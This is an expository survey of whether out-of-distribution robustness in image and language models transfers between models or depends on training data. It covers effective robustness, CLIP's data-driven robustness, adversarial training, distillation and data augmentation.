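# Is out-of-distribution robustness a transferable property, or is it tied to training data?

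## Robustness, transfer and how both are measured

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and their developers usually test them on more examples from the same source. In use, the data can come from a different source. If a network learned to name animals from one set of camera traps, images from a park's new cameras will have different angles, lighting and backgrounds. A tumour detector may be used on tissue that another hospital stained differently. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. Data from the training source are in distribution (ID), data from a different source are out of distribution (OOD), and a model is robust out of distribution if it keeps working on OOD inputs.

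Models differ greatly in robustness, and producing it can take hundreds of millions of training images or a training procedure that attacks the model at every step. Researchers are therefore interested in transferring it from one model to another. If robustness sits in a model's outputs, features or weights, a developer could build one robust model and copy the property into others with much less effort. If it is a by-product of particular data, the copy may be robust only on the kinds of input those data covered. Developers of large language models face a similar problem with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as they intend. They want to know whether the good behaviour holds in situations that the training did not contain, and whether a second model can inherit it.

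The measuring tools come mostly from image classification, where researchers worked them out between about 2015 and 2021.

### Three kinds of shift

The standard training set in this literature is ImageNet, which contains about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. One class is the payphone, and there are three quite different ways to make a payphone hard to recognise.

A natural shift arises in data that nobody has modified. For example, the test set ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ObjectNet has photographs of real objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints, and ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one standard network misclassified. The mildest natural shift is ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs whose makers followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely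 as they could.

A corruption is a synthetic change chosen without regard to the model, such as artificial fog laid over the original payphone photograph. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 such changes at five severities each. Most resemble everyday image problems, such as Gaussian noise, which can appear in a dark room, or motion blur, which a moving camera can cause.

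An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a model err. The payphone photograph might look untouched, with no pixel altered by more than 2/255 of the brightness range, but the classifier gets it wrong because the attacker chose the alterations by examining that classifier. Formally, if a classifier with class scores $g_k$ correctly puts an input $x$ in class $c$, a changed input $z$ is adversarial when it lies within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and the highest score $g_k(z)$ belongs to another class.

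Hendrycks and Dietterich write the last two kinds of robustness as different quantities, which makes it plain why one need not bring the other. Corruption robustness is an average over corruptions $c$ from some set $C$, and adversarial robustness is a minimum over perturbations $\delta$ within a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

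A model can label almost every randomly noised photograph correctly even if changing the image in one particular direction changes its prediction. Random noise will hardly ever hit that direction, but an attacker will find it. Natural shifts change images even more. A drawing of a payphone, for example, differs from a photograph by far more than a small perturbation, and adding synthetic fog to a photograph would not produce it.

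*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes mostly did not predict robustness to natural ones. Among models that departed from standard ImageNet training, robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2, after a correction for overall accuracy that the next part explains. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05, effectively zero. However, adversarially trained models did gain on tests that require the same answer across neighbouring video frames, and some gained on ImageNet-R. Neighbouring frames differ by small perturbations, so the gain on video is roughly what one would expect, but the gain on ImageNet-R is harder to explain.

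Success on one natural shift doesn't guarantee success on another either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on one dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The team also correlated OOD scores between pairs of test sets after removing the part of each score that ID performance predicted. For the same pair, the correlation could be positive in one model and negative in another. The study used fairly small models, a single task and at most 128 training examples, so the result is best read as a warning against trusting any one OOD test.

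### Effective robustness

Accuracy on the shifted test set is a misleading measure of robustness because it also depends on how accurate the model was before the shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model lost 14 points and the first only 5, yet the second has OOD accuracy one point higher because it was more accurate before the shift.

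Their remedy is to ask how much OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. Take many ordinary models, plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, and fit a baseline curve $b$ that turns an ID accuracy into an expected OOD accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - b\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big).$$

An ordinary model sits on the curve and scores about zero.

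The best-known case is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. For a model with 75% ImageNet accuracy, the baseline therefore predicts about 63% on ImageNetV2, but a CLIP model scores about 69%. The 6-point difference is CLIP's effective robustness, which Fang and colleagues attribute mainly to its diverse training data.

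Positive effective robustness doesn't necessarily make an intervention worthwhile, since the intervention may have reduced accuracy on both test sets, but less on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues therefore pair the measure with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the intervention causes. On one video-frame test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet among models with one standard architecture, ResNet-50, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so the adversarially trained models were on average less accurate on the video frames than the ordinary model.

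The choice of ID test set matters too. CLIP's 6 points are the margin above what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, cite a finding by Shi and co-workers (2023) that when YFCC-15M, a large set of captioned photographs, is added to ImageNet as a source distribution, no model in the comparison is significantly more robust than the others, including CLIP. Effective robustness is defined relative to a pair of distributions and a population of baseline models, so its value can change when any of them does.

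### The straight line behind the baseline

All of this is useful only if OOD accuracy stays close to the baseline. On many shifts it stays very close. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and found a linear relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy after applying the probit transform to both. The probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. On that scale, a line explains 99.6% of the variance in ImageNetV2 accuracy across 219 models. More training data from the same source, longer training and different hyperparameters move a model along the line but not off it.

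Suppose the baseline from the CLIP example has slope one on the probit scale. The first model's ID accuracy of 75% becomes 0.674 and its predicted OOD accuracy of 63% becomes 0.332, a drop of about 0.343. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the same drop goes from 1.282 to 0.939, which is an OOD accuracy of 82.6%. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy is 12 points for the first model and about 7 for the second, although both lie on the baseline and so have no effective robustness.

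Some papers instead report the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, which for the same reason can't be compared directly with a residual above a fitted baseline. In the calculation above, the ratio rises from 0.84 to 0.92 for two models on the same baseline. The two measures gave similar results when Crabbé and colleagues computed both for CLIP models, but they disagreed in Ponnock's *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which uses "effective robustness" for the ratio. Ponnock trained students to copy a teacher's attention maps, the patterns that determine which parts of an image a transformer combines. Over 15 runs, the ratio rose with the length of training, at a correlation of 0.978, while the correlation for the residual was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on the baseline models. The students were gaining OOD accuracy, but more slowly than their ID gains predicted. Ponnock's baseline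 is limited (24 models at most, all between 82.5% and 89.3% ID accuracy), but the residual's correlation stayed negative under every usable fit.

Why should there be a line? Miller and colleagues offer a toy model that bears directly on whether robustness comes from data. There are two classes, $y=\pm1$. The inputs of each form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with centre $y\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the centre by $\alpha$, pushes it a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has ID accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sigma\|\theta\|)$. Putting in the shifted centre and spread gives

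$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term gives the line, which has slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last term measures how closely the classifier's direction aligns with the shift's. If the classifier contains no information about $\Delta$, this alignment is of order $1/\sqrt d$ and vanishes in high dimensions, so every such classifier falls on the line regardless of how it was trained.

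A model can leave the line only if $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are related. An attacker who picks $\Delta$ after inspecting $\theta$ can make the last term large and negative, which is why ID accuracy predicts so little about adversarial robustness. Pretraining on additional data may instead supply information about $\Delta$ and lift a model above the line. In this toy setting, effective robustness therefore comes from information about the shift, and data are the natural source. But the algebra does not require $\theta$ to get that information directly from the data. Training on the outputs of a teacher that had seen the right data could in principle work just as well.

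In the toy model, effective robustness can also improve without extra data. If the clouds are stretched instead of round and the shift adds round noise, accuracies no longer follow the line, and a standard penalty on large weights improves effective robustness. Miller and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The line explained only 44% of the variance with ordinary Gaussian noise, but 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

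The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy also fails in other ways on real data. On Camelyon17, which tests models on tumour slides from an unseen hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% OOD. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no signal about the label, can turn the correlation negative, so that models with higher ID accuracy do worse OOD. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies provenance shift, in which the mix of labels from each data source changes, and found over five runs that worst-group accuracy ID did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy OOD. When models scatter this much around the baseline, an effective robustness of a few points means very little.

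### Attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness has its own yardstick, robust accuracy: the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original input and takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the model's loss $L$. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region $\mathcal S$ around the original input $x$, the attack projects the result back:

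$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ with a low average loss on the data. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average *worst-case* loss:

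$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. In practice, each training step replaces the images in a batch with adversarial versions made against the current model, then updates the parameters as usual. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried. A low value of the objective guarantees resistance only to perturbations in $\mathcal S$.

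A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes it too high. PGD can fail for numerical reasons. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of its loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to exactly zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its decisions.

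*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to close such loopholes. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Nearly all had lower robust accuracy than reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. AutoAttack then became the common standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences. Robust accuracies reported before 2020, and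 later ones based on PGD alone, are probably somewhat too high.

### Distillation

The main tool for moving a property between models is knowledge distillation, which trains a student model to match the outputs of a teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave it its standard form. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with

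$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. With scores of 10, 5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. A temperature of 5 gives 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes the wrong answers probable enough for their ranking to affect training. That ranking is valuable because it contains information that the label alone does not. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The full set of probabilities is the student's soft label.

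The student trains on a transfer set of inputs $x$, with or without true labels $y$, to minimise

$$\lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p^{T}_{\text{student}}(x)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at temperature $T$. CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the true label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The factor $T^2$ compensates for softening, which scales the gradients by about $1/T^2$.

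The first distillation experiments suggested that a student can learn more than accuracy from its teacher. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on handwritten digits jittered by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller network trained without a teacher made 146. A student of that smaller size made 74 errors after distillation from the large network, although its transfer set contained no jittered digits.

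### Three questions

"Is robustness transferable?" is too coarse for an experiment to answer. It contains three questions, and a yes to one leaves the others open.

1. Can a different model acquire the robustness?
2. Can it do so without the data that produced it?
3. Does the acquired robustness reach inputs that data did not cover?

An early result on adversarial robustness shows that one model can pass robustness to another, but not whether that robustness is independent of the training data. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled an adversarially trained teacher into a smaller network using only clean CIFAR-10 images. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the teacher had a robust accuracy of 44.5% and the student reached 38.2%, whereas students of an ordinary teacher scored zero. Other robust teachers in the study passed on much less, which led the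 team to develop ARD, a method that adds adversarial inputs to the distillation. The student in the first experiment used no adversarial examples, but it still trained on CIFAR-10 images, as its teacher had. The test also used the kind of small perturbation that the teacher had trained against, so it does not show whether the robustness extends to other kinds of change. A test on drawings or fog would have begun to address that.

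Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the student never saw the digit in training. It still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised one output bias. They chose the size of that correction on the test set, which inflates the figure, and without the correction the student missed 133 of the 1,010 test 3s. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 on images of other digits, so it didn't need the relevant examples itself. But the teacher had trained on thousands of 3s, so testing the third question requires inputs that are new to the teacher as well.

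## Training-data composition and robustness to natural shifts

CLIP's robustness came as a surprise in 2021. For years, researchers had looked for algorithms that would make image classifiers robust to shifts such as those in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but none had raised effective robustness on these datasets. Some models trained on very large image collections had gained a point or two. CLIP gained about six points on ImageNetV2 and was also robust to many other natural shifts.

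It was hard to tell why, because CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways at once. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. It is trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a payphone", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt vector is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no training on that particular set of classes.

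Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution (what kinds of images it contains), language in training (the captions), language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They left out architecture because OpenAI had already found that it made no difference to CLIP's robustness. If the captions or the loss were responsible, a developer could get a robust model by applying the same method to whatever images were available, but the method would be of little use without CLIP's training images if those were the cause.

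### Four causes that explain little

Earlier experiments had already suggested that dataset size alone does not determine effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to one thirty-second, and on subsets with 500, 250 and 125 classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. Miller and colleagues found that more data from the same source leaves a model on its trend line, and this held even for random samples of 1% of CIFAR-10. Both experiments varied only the amount of the same data, and neither went beyond the size of ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues left open that size might matter once accuracy on the original distribution is nearly saturated. But even a much larger dataset does not guarantee effective robustness. One network in their collection was trained on 300 million images and had an effective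 robustness of −0.23 points.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and real captions. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, and an older ImageNet release lists their web addresses, which the team used to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written. One photograph of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 ImageNet training images with both labels and text. The text includes the class name for 94% of them.

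They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and trained the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the images and labels. On most natural shifts the two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues later retested the same ImageNet-Captions models, which Fang's team had supplied, and also found no effective robustness.

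The loss and the prompts did no better as explanations. Several contrastive methods that use only images gave little or no effective robustness when the images came from ImageNet. For the prompts, the team ran more than a hundred variations, some padded with random words. A few raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would. (Random guessing is equally accurate on every test set, so it loses nothing under a shift.)

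### Changing the images

The remaining possible explanation was the images themselves. YFCC-15M is a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs, and CLIP models trained on it show effective robustness. Fang and colleagues tested whether a model could get the same robustness from these photographs with almost no language. They first trained a network with SimCLR, a method that teaches it to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and different vectors to different images. Next they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. If a caption contained exactly one, they used it as the label and discarded the rest of the text. They then fine-tuned the network as a classifier on the resulting 1.7 million labelled images, about 11% of the set.

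The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Two very different methods therefore produced similar effective robustness from the same images, while contrastive training without text produced a robust model from YFCC images but not from ImageNet images. I find this comparison across methods and datasets more convincing than any of the experiments that ruled out a single factor.

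Fang et al. (2022) concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied web images without sorting them into classes.

These models had ImageNet accuracies of roughly 30% to 50%, so the argument depends on the trend lines continuing to higher accuracies. The evidence also comes from only two sources of images.

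### The same gain by another yardstick

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that CLIP's advantage depends on using ImageNet as the only in-distribution test set. When they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, models trained on YFCC looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet, but the order reversed when they predicted it from accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

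Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID test sets at once:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) + c.$$

The logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, stretches the scale near 0 and 1 much as the probit does. With this baseline, the average effective robustness of YFCC models over four natural shifts fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For CLIP models trained on LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00. The baseline was fitted partly to those models, so their small residuals are less impressive. But the average also fell from 22.59 to 1.30 for LAION models that other researchers had trained and that were not used in the fit.

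A LAION model still recognises far more sketches than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. But under the new measure, that advantage counts as ordinary accuracy on a broader training distribution, which leaves hardly any robustness that a training method could transfer to other data.

### Mixing data sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether combining several data sources makes a model more robust, as it should if diverse data produce robustness. The study used six sources of captioned images, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and Shutterstock. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock images gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit images on ObjectNet, while all six sources produced the same trend on ImageNetV2.

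Combining two training sources produced robustness between that of each source alone. A model trained on 7.5 million YFCC images and 7.5 million LAION images had a trend line between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source. Using all 30 million images gave the same intermediate line, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models also put the result on the line of a single model trained on the mixture.

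Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a toy model much like the one behind the straight line. There are again two classes and a linear classifier, but each dataset now has its own direction $\theta$, along which its two classes lie apart. On the probit scale, a classifier trained on data with direction $\theta$ falls on a line through the point of random guessing, with slope

$$\frac{\rho_{\mathrm{OOD}}\cos(\theta_{\mathrm{OOD}},\theta)}{\rho_{\mathrm{ID}}\cos(\theta_{\mathrm{ID}},\theta)},$$

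where $\rho$ measures how strong the signal in a test set is relative to its noise. The size of the training set and the training algorithm scale both accuracies by the same factor and cancel out, which is why random subsampling leaves a model on its line.

Mixing two sources gives a direction between theirs, and so a slope between theirs. Suppose the ID and OOD directions are 60° apart and the two values of $\rho$ are equal. A source that points in the ID direction gives a slope of $\cos 60°/\cos 0° = 0.5$. A source halfway between the two test directions gives a slope of 1, or no loss under the shift. If the signals of these two sources are equally strong, an equal mixture of them points 15° from the ID direction and gives a slope of $\cos 45°/\cos 15° \approx 0.73$.

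The toy model also suggests that filtering data with a robust model can transfer some of its robustness to a new model. Suppose a developer filters a large, noisy dataset this way, with a higher chance of keeping examples that agree more closely with the robust model. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training on the filtered data gives, on average, a better slope than training on the unfiltered data, but never a better slope than the robust model's. LAION's makers did something similar when they used CLIP to discard images that matched their captions poorly. It is uncertain whether this made LAION models more robust, because the proof covers only the toy model and Nguyen and colleagues did not train on the unfiltered web data for comparison.

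### Near-duplicates and whole domains

Web data could also make a model look robust simply by containing the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no similar counterpart in its training data, but up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there.

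To measure how much CLIP's performance depended on such images, the team took 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than any ImageNet training image was. They measured similarity by the angle between the vectors a CLIP encoder produces for two images. This removed 8.3 million images, far more than the near-duplicates alone, and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

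A CLIP model trained on the remaining data scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2% before the deletion. Its ImageNet accuracy was 68.3%, which corresponds to only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch on the trend line for ImageNet models. The model was still about 30 points above that trend, and the team concluded that CLIP learns more general features from large and diverse data.

Another explanation is that the training data still contained examples of the styles that the tests assumed to be new. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by an overlapping team (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), called this domain contamination. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings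 and paintings) or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. After the 2023 team had pruned LAION against all six of its test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

The 2024 team then built LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million images with the renditions and ambiguous cases filtered out. They trained CLIP models on it and on equally large random samples of LAION, and compared them on each test set $T$ by their relative corrected OOD accuracy:

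$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_T(\text{model trained on } n \text{ natural images})}{\mathrm{acc}_T(\text{model trained on } n \text{ random LAION images})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the model loses nothing by training only on natural images. After the team also removed misplaced images from the test sets, the ratio was around 1 or higher on test sets of natural images but only about 0.4 on most sets of renditions. Increasing the training set from 4 million to 57 million natural images barely changed the ratio.

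The strict filter discarded many ambiguous images along with the renditions, but losing the ambiguous images probably did not contribute to the drop in accuracy on renditions. Average accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets was 39.6% for the model trained on a random LAION sample and 17.8% for the one trained on LAION-Natural. Replacing 13 million of the natural images in LAION-Natural with renditions, without restoring any ambiguous ones, raised accuracy on the rendition sets to 40.8% and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

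The 2023 and 2024 results are therefore compatible. CLIP can recognize sketches of dogs without having trained on any if its training data includes photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, but it does much worse if the data contains no sketches at all. The apparent robustness to an unfamiliar style in the first study was largely an ability to recombine familiar styles and objects. Domain contamination may also partly explain why the advantage of LAION models disappeared in Shi and colleagues' analysis, since a test set held out from LAION can contain renditions too.

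The loss was confined to renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mostly of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Training on varied web photographs therefore makes a model robust to some changes between photographs. But the team did not remove images with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds from LAION-Natural, so this robustness could also depend on similar examples in the training data.

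### Styles missing from the training data

Models do generalise somewhat to a new style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles. They kept the total amount of data comparable and always tested on sketches of the same classes.

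| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding other non-photographic styles, without any sketches, closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Adding sketches of unrelated classes closed about 70%. That setup resembles the 2023 pruning experiment, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same recombination explains why CLIP did so well there.

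The third row is odd because adding some sketches made the model slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut. If the training sketches show only a limited set of classes, the model may predict one of those classes for any new sketch. The drop disappeared when the added sketches showed classes that were not possible answers.

These gains from diversity seem to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that mixing data sources dilutes robustness. The results probably differ because the studies started from different data. Kempf and colleagues added styles that were almost absent from the original data. Nguyen and colleagues mostly blended web collections that were already broad and compared the blend with the best single source, so mixing probably replaced useful images with less useful ones.

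In one experiment, a CLIP model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles from classes it had seen only in other styles. Removing the names of styles from the captions brought the model's final vectors for doodles closer to those for other images, yet accuracy on the unseen classes stayed near zero. Inside the network, doodles still shared fewer active neurons with other styles. The model had apparently learned to process doodles separately, so what it had learned about an object from photographs or paintings did not help it classify doodles of that object. The training sets had at most about 10 million images, and the result might differ at web scale.

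### What captions may add

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. More diverse styles helped the classifiers too, but CLIP was consistently better. They suggest that rich captions explain the difference, which would give language a larger role than Fang and colleagues found.

Other comparisons disagree about whether training on captions improves robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Santurkar and co-workers (2022) in which training on images and text produced more robust models than SimCLR, provided that the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. But when Feuer, Joshi and colleagues assembled a dataset with labels and captions for 100 ImageNet classes, they found that, at high accuracy, ordinary classifiers were more robust than models trained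 on captions. One classifier trained on 2.4 million images matched the accuracy and robustness of a CLIP model that had the same type of image encoder but was trained on 400 million images.

Two features of that study may favour the classifiers. Some labels came from people who had checked the images, and the main measure was average accuracy on the shifted test sets, not corrected for in-distribution accuracy. Feuer and colleagues also found that architecture, model size, image resolution and the choice of classes could matter substantially, so Fang and colleagues' "almost exclusively" is probably too strong.

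*AspectCLIP* (2026) changes CLIP's training objective to allow for the many different captions that can correctly describe one image, and reports higher accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than earlier methods. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 35.5% to 36.8% when a simple classifier used the model's features, so some of the OOD gain may be what usually accompanies higher ImageNet accuracy. Better captions or objectives may well add some robustness, but they have not made up for missing data. Kempf and colleagues' CLIP models were also trained with captions, yet those trained almost entirely on photographs recognised fewer than one in five of the test sketches.

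## Data augmentation and adversarial training

Developers who can't collect varied images can create some of the variety through data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images, such as rotated, recoloured or noisy ones, and keeps their labels. If this teaches a model to ignore surface changes in general, a short list of transformations could replace much of the diverse data behind CLIP's robustness. If the model learns to ignore only those transformations, its robustness is still tied to its training data.

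Early evidence suggested that robustness is tied to training data. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018) trained networks from scratch on distorted ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories. A network trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

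Training on more distortions did not fix this. A single network learned eight distortions at once, but it scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise missing from its training. Guessing would score 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

### Variety and similarity

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, attributed such failures to networks memorising fixed distortions, and tried to prevent this with variety. For each training image, AugMix builds three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotation, translation or a reduction in the number of colour levels. It blends the three results in random proportions, then blends the outcome with the original image. The model trains on the original and two of these blends, with the loss

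$$L(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_{1};\,p_{2}).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is the average KL divergence of the three predictions from their mean, so the second term trains the model to give all three versions similar probabilities.

AugMix excluded every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, including all noise and blur. It still cut one network's error on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption test, from 26.9% to 11.2%. Random chains of operations alone cut it to 17.0%, while AutoAugment, a tuned augmentation scheme, cut it only to 23.9%. Full AugMix also beat both methods on ImageNet-C, but there AutoAugment did better than random chains, so variety in the augmentations is probably not the whole explanation.

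A robustness test may be unfair even when the training augmentations exclude the test corruptions by name. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with augmentations that contained no motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Geometric augmentations helped a lot, but colour augmentations did not help, probably because overlaying shifted copies of an image, as AugMix does, produces something very like a blur.

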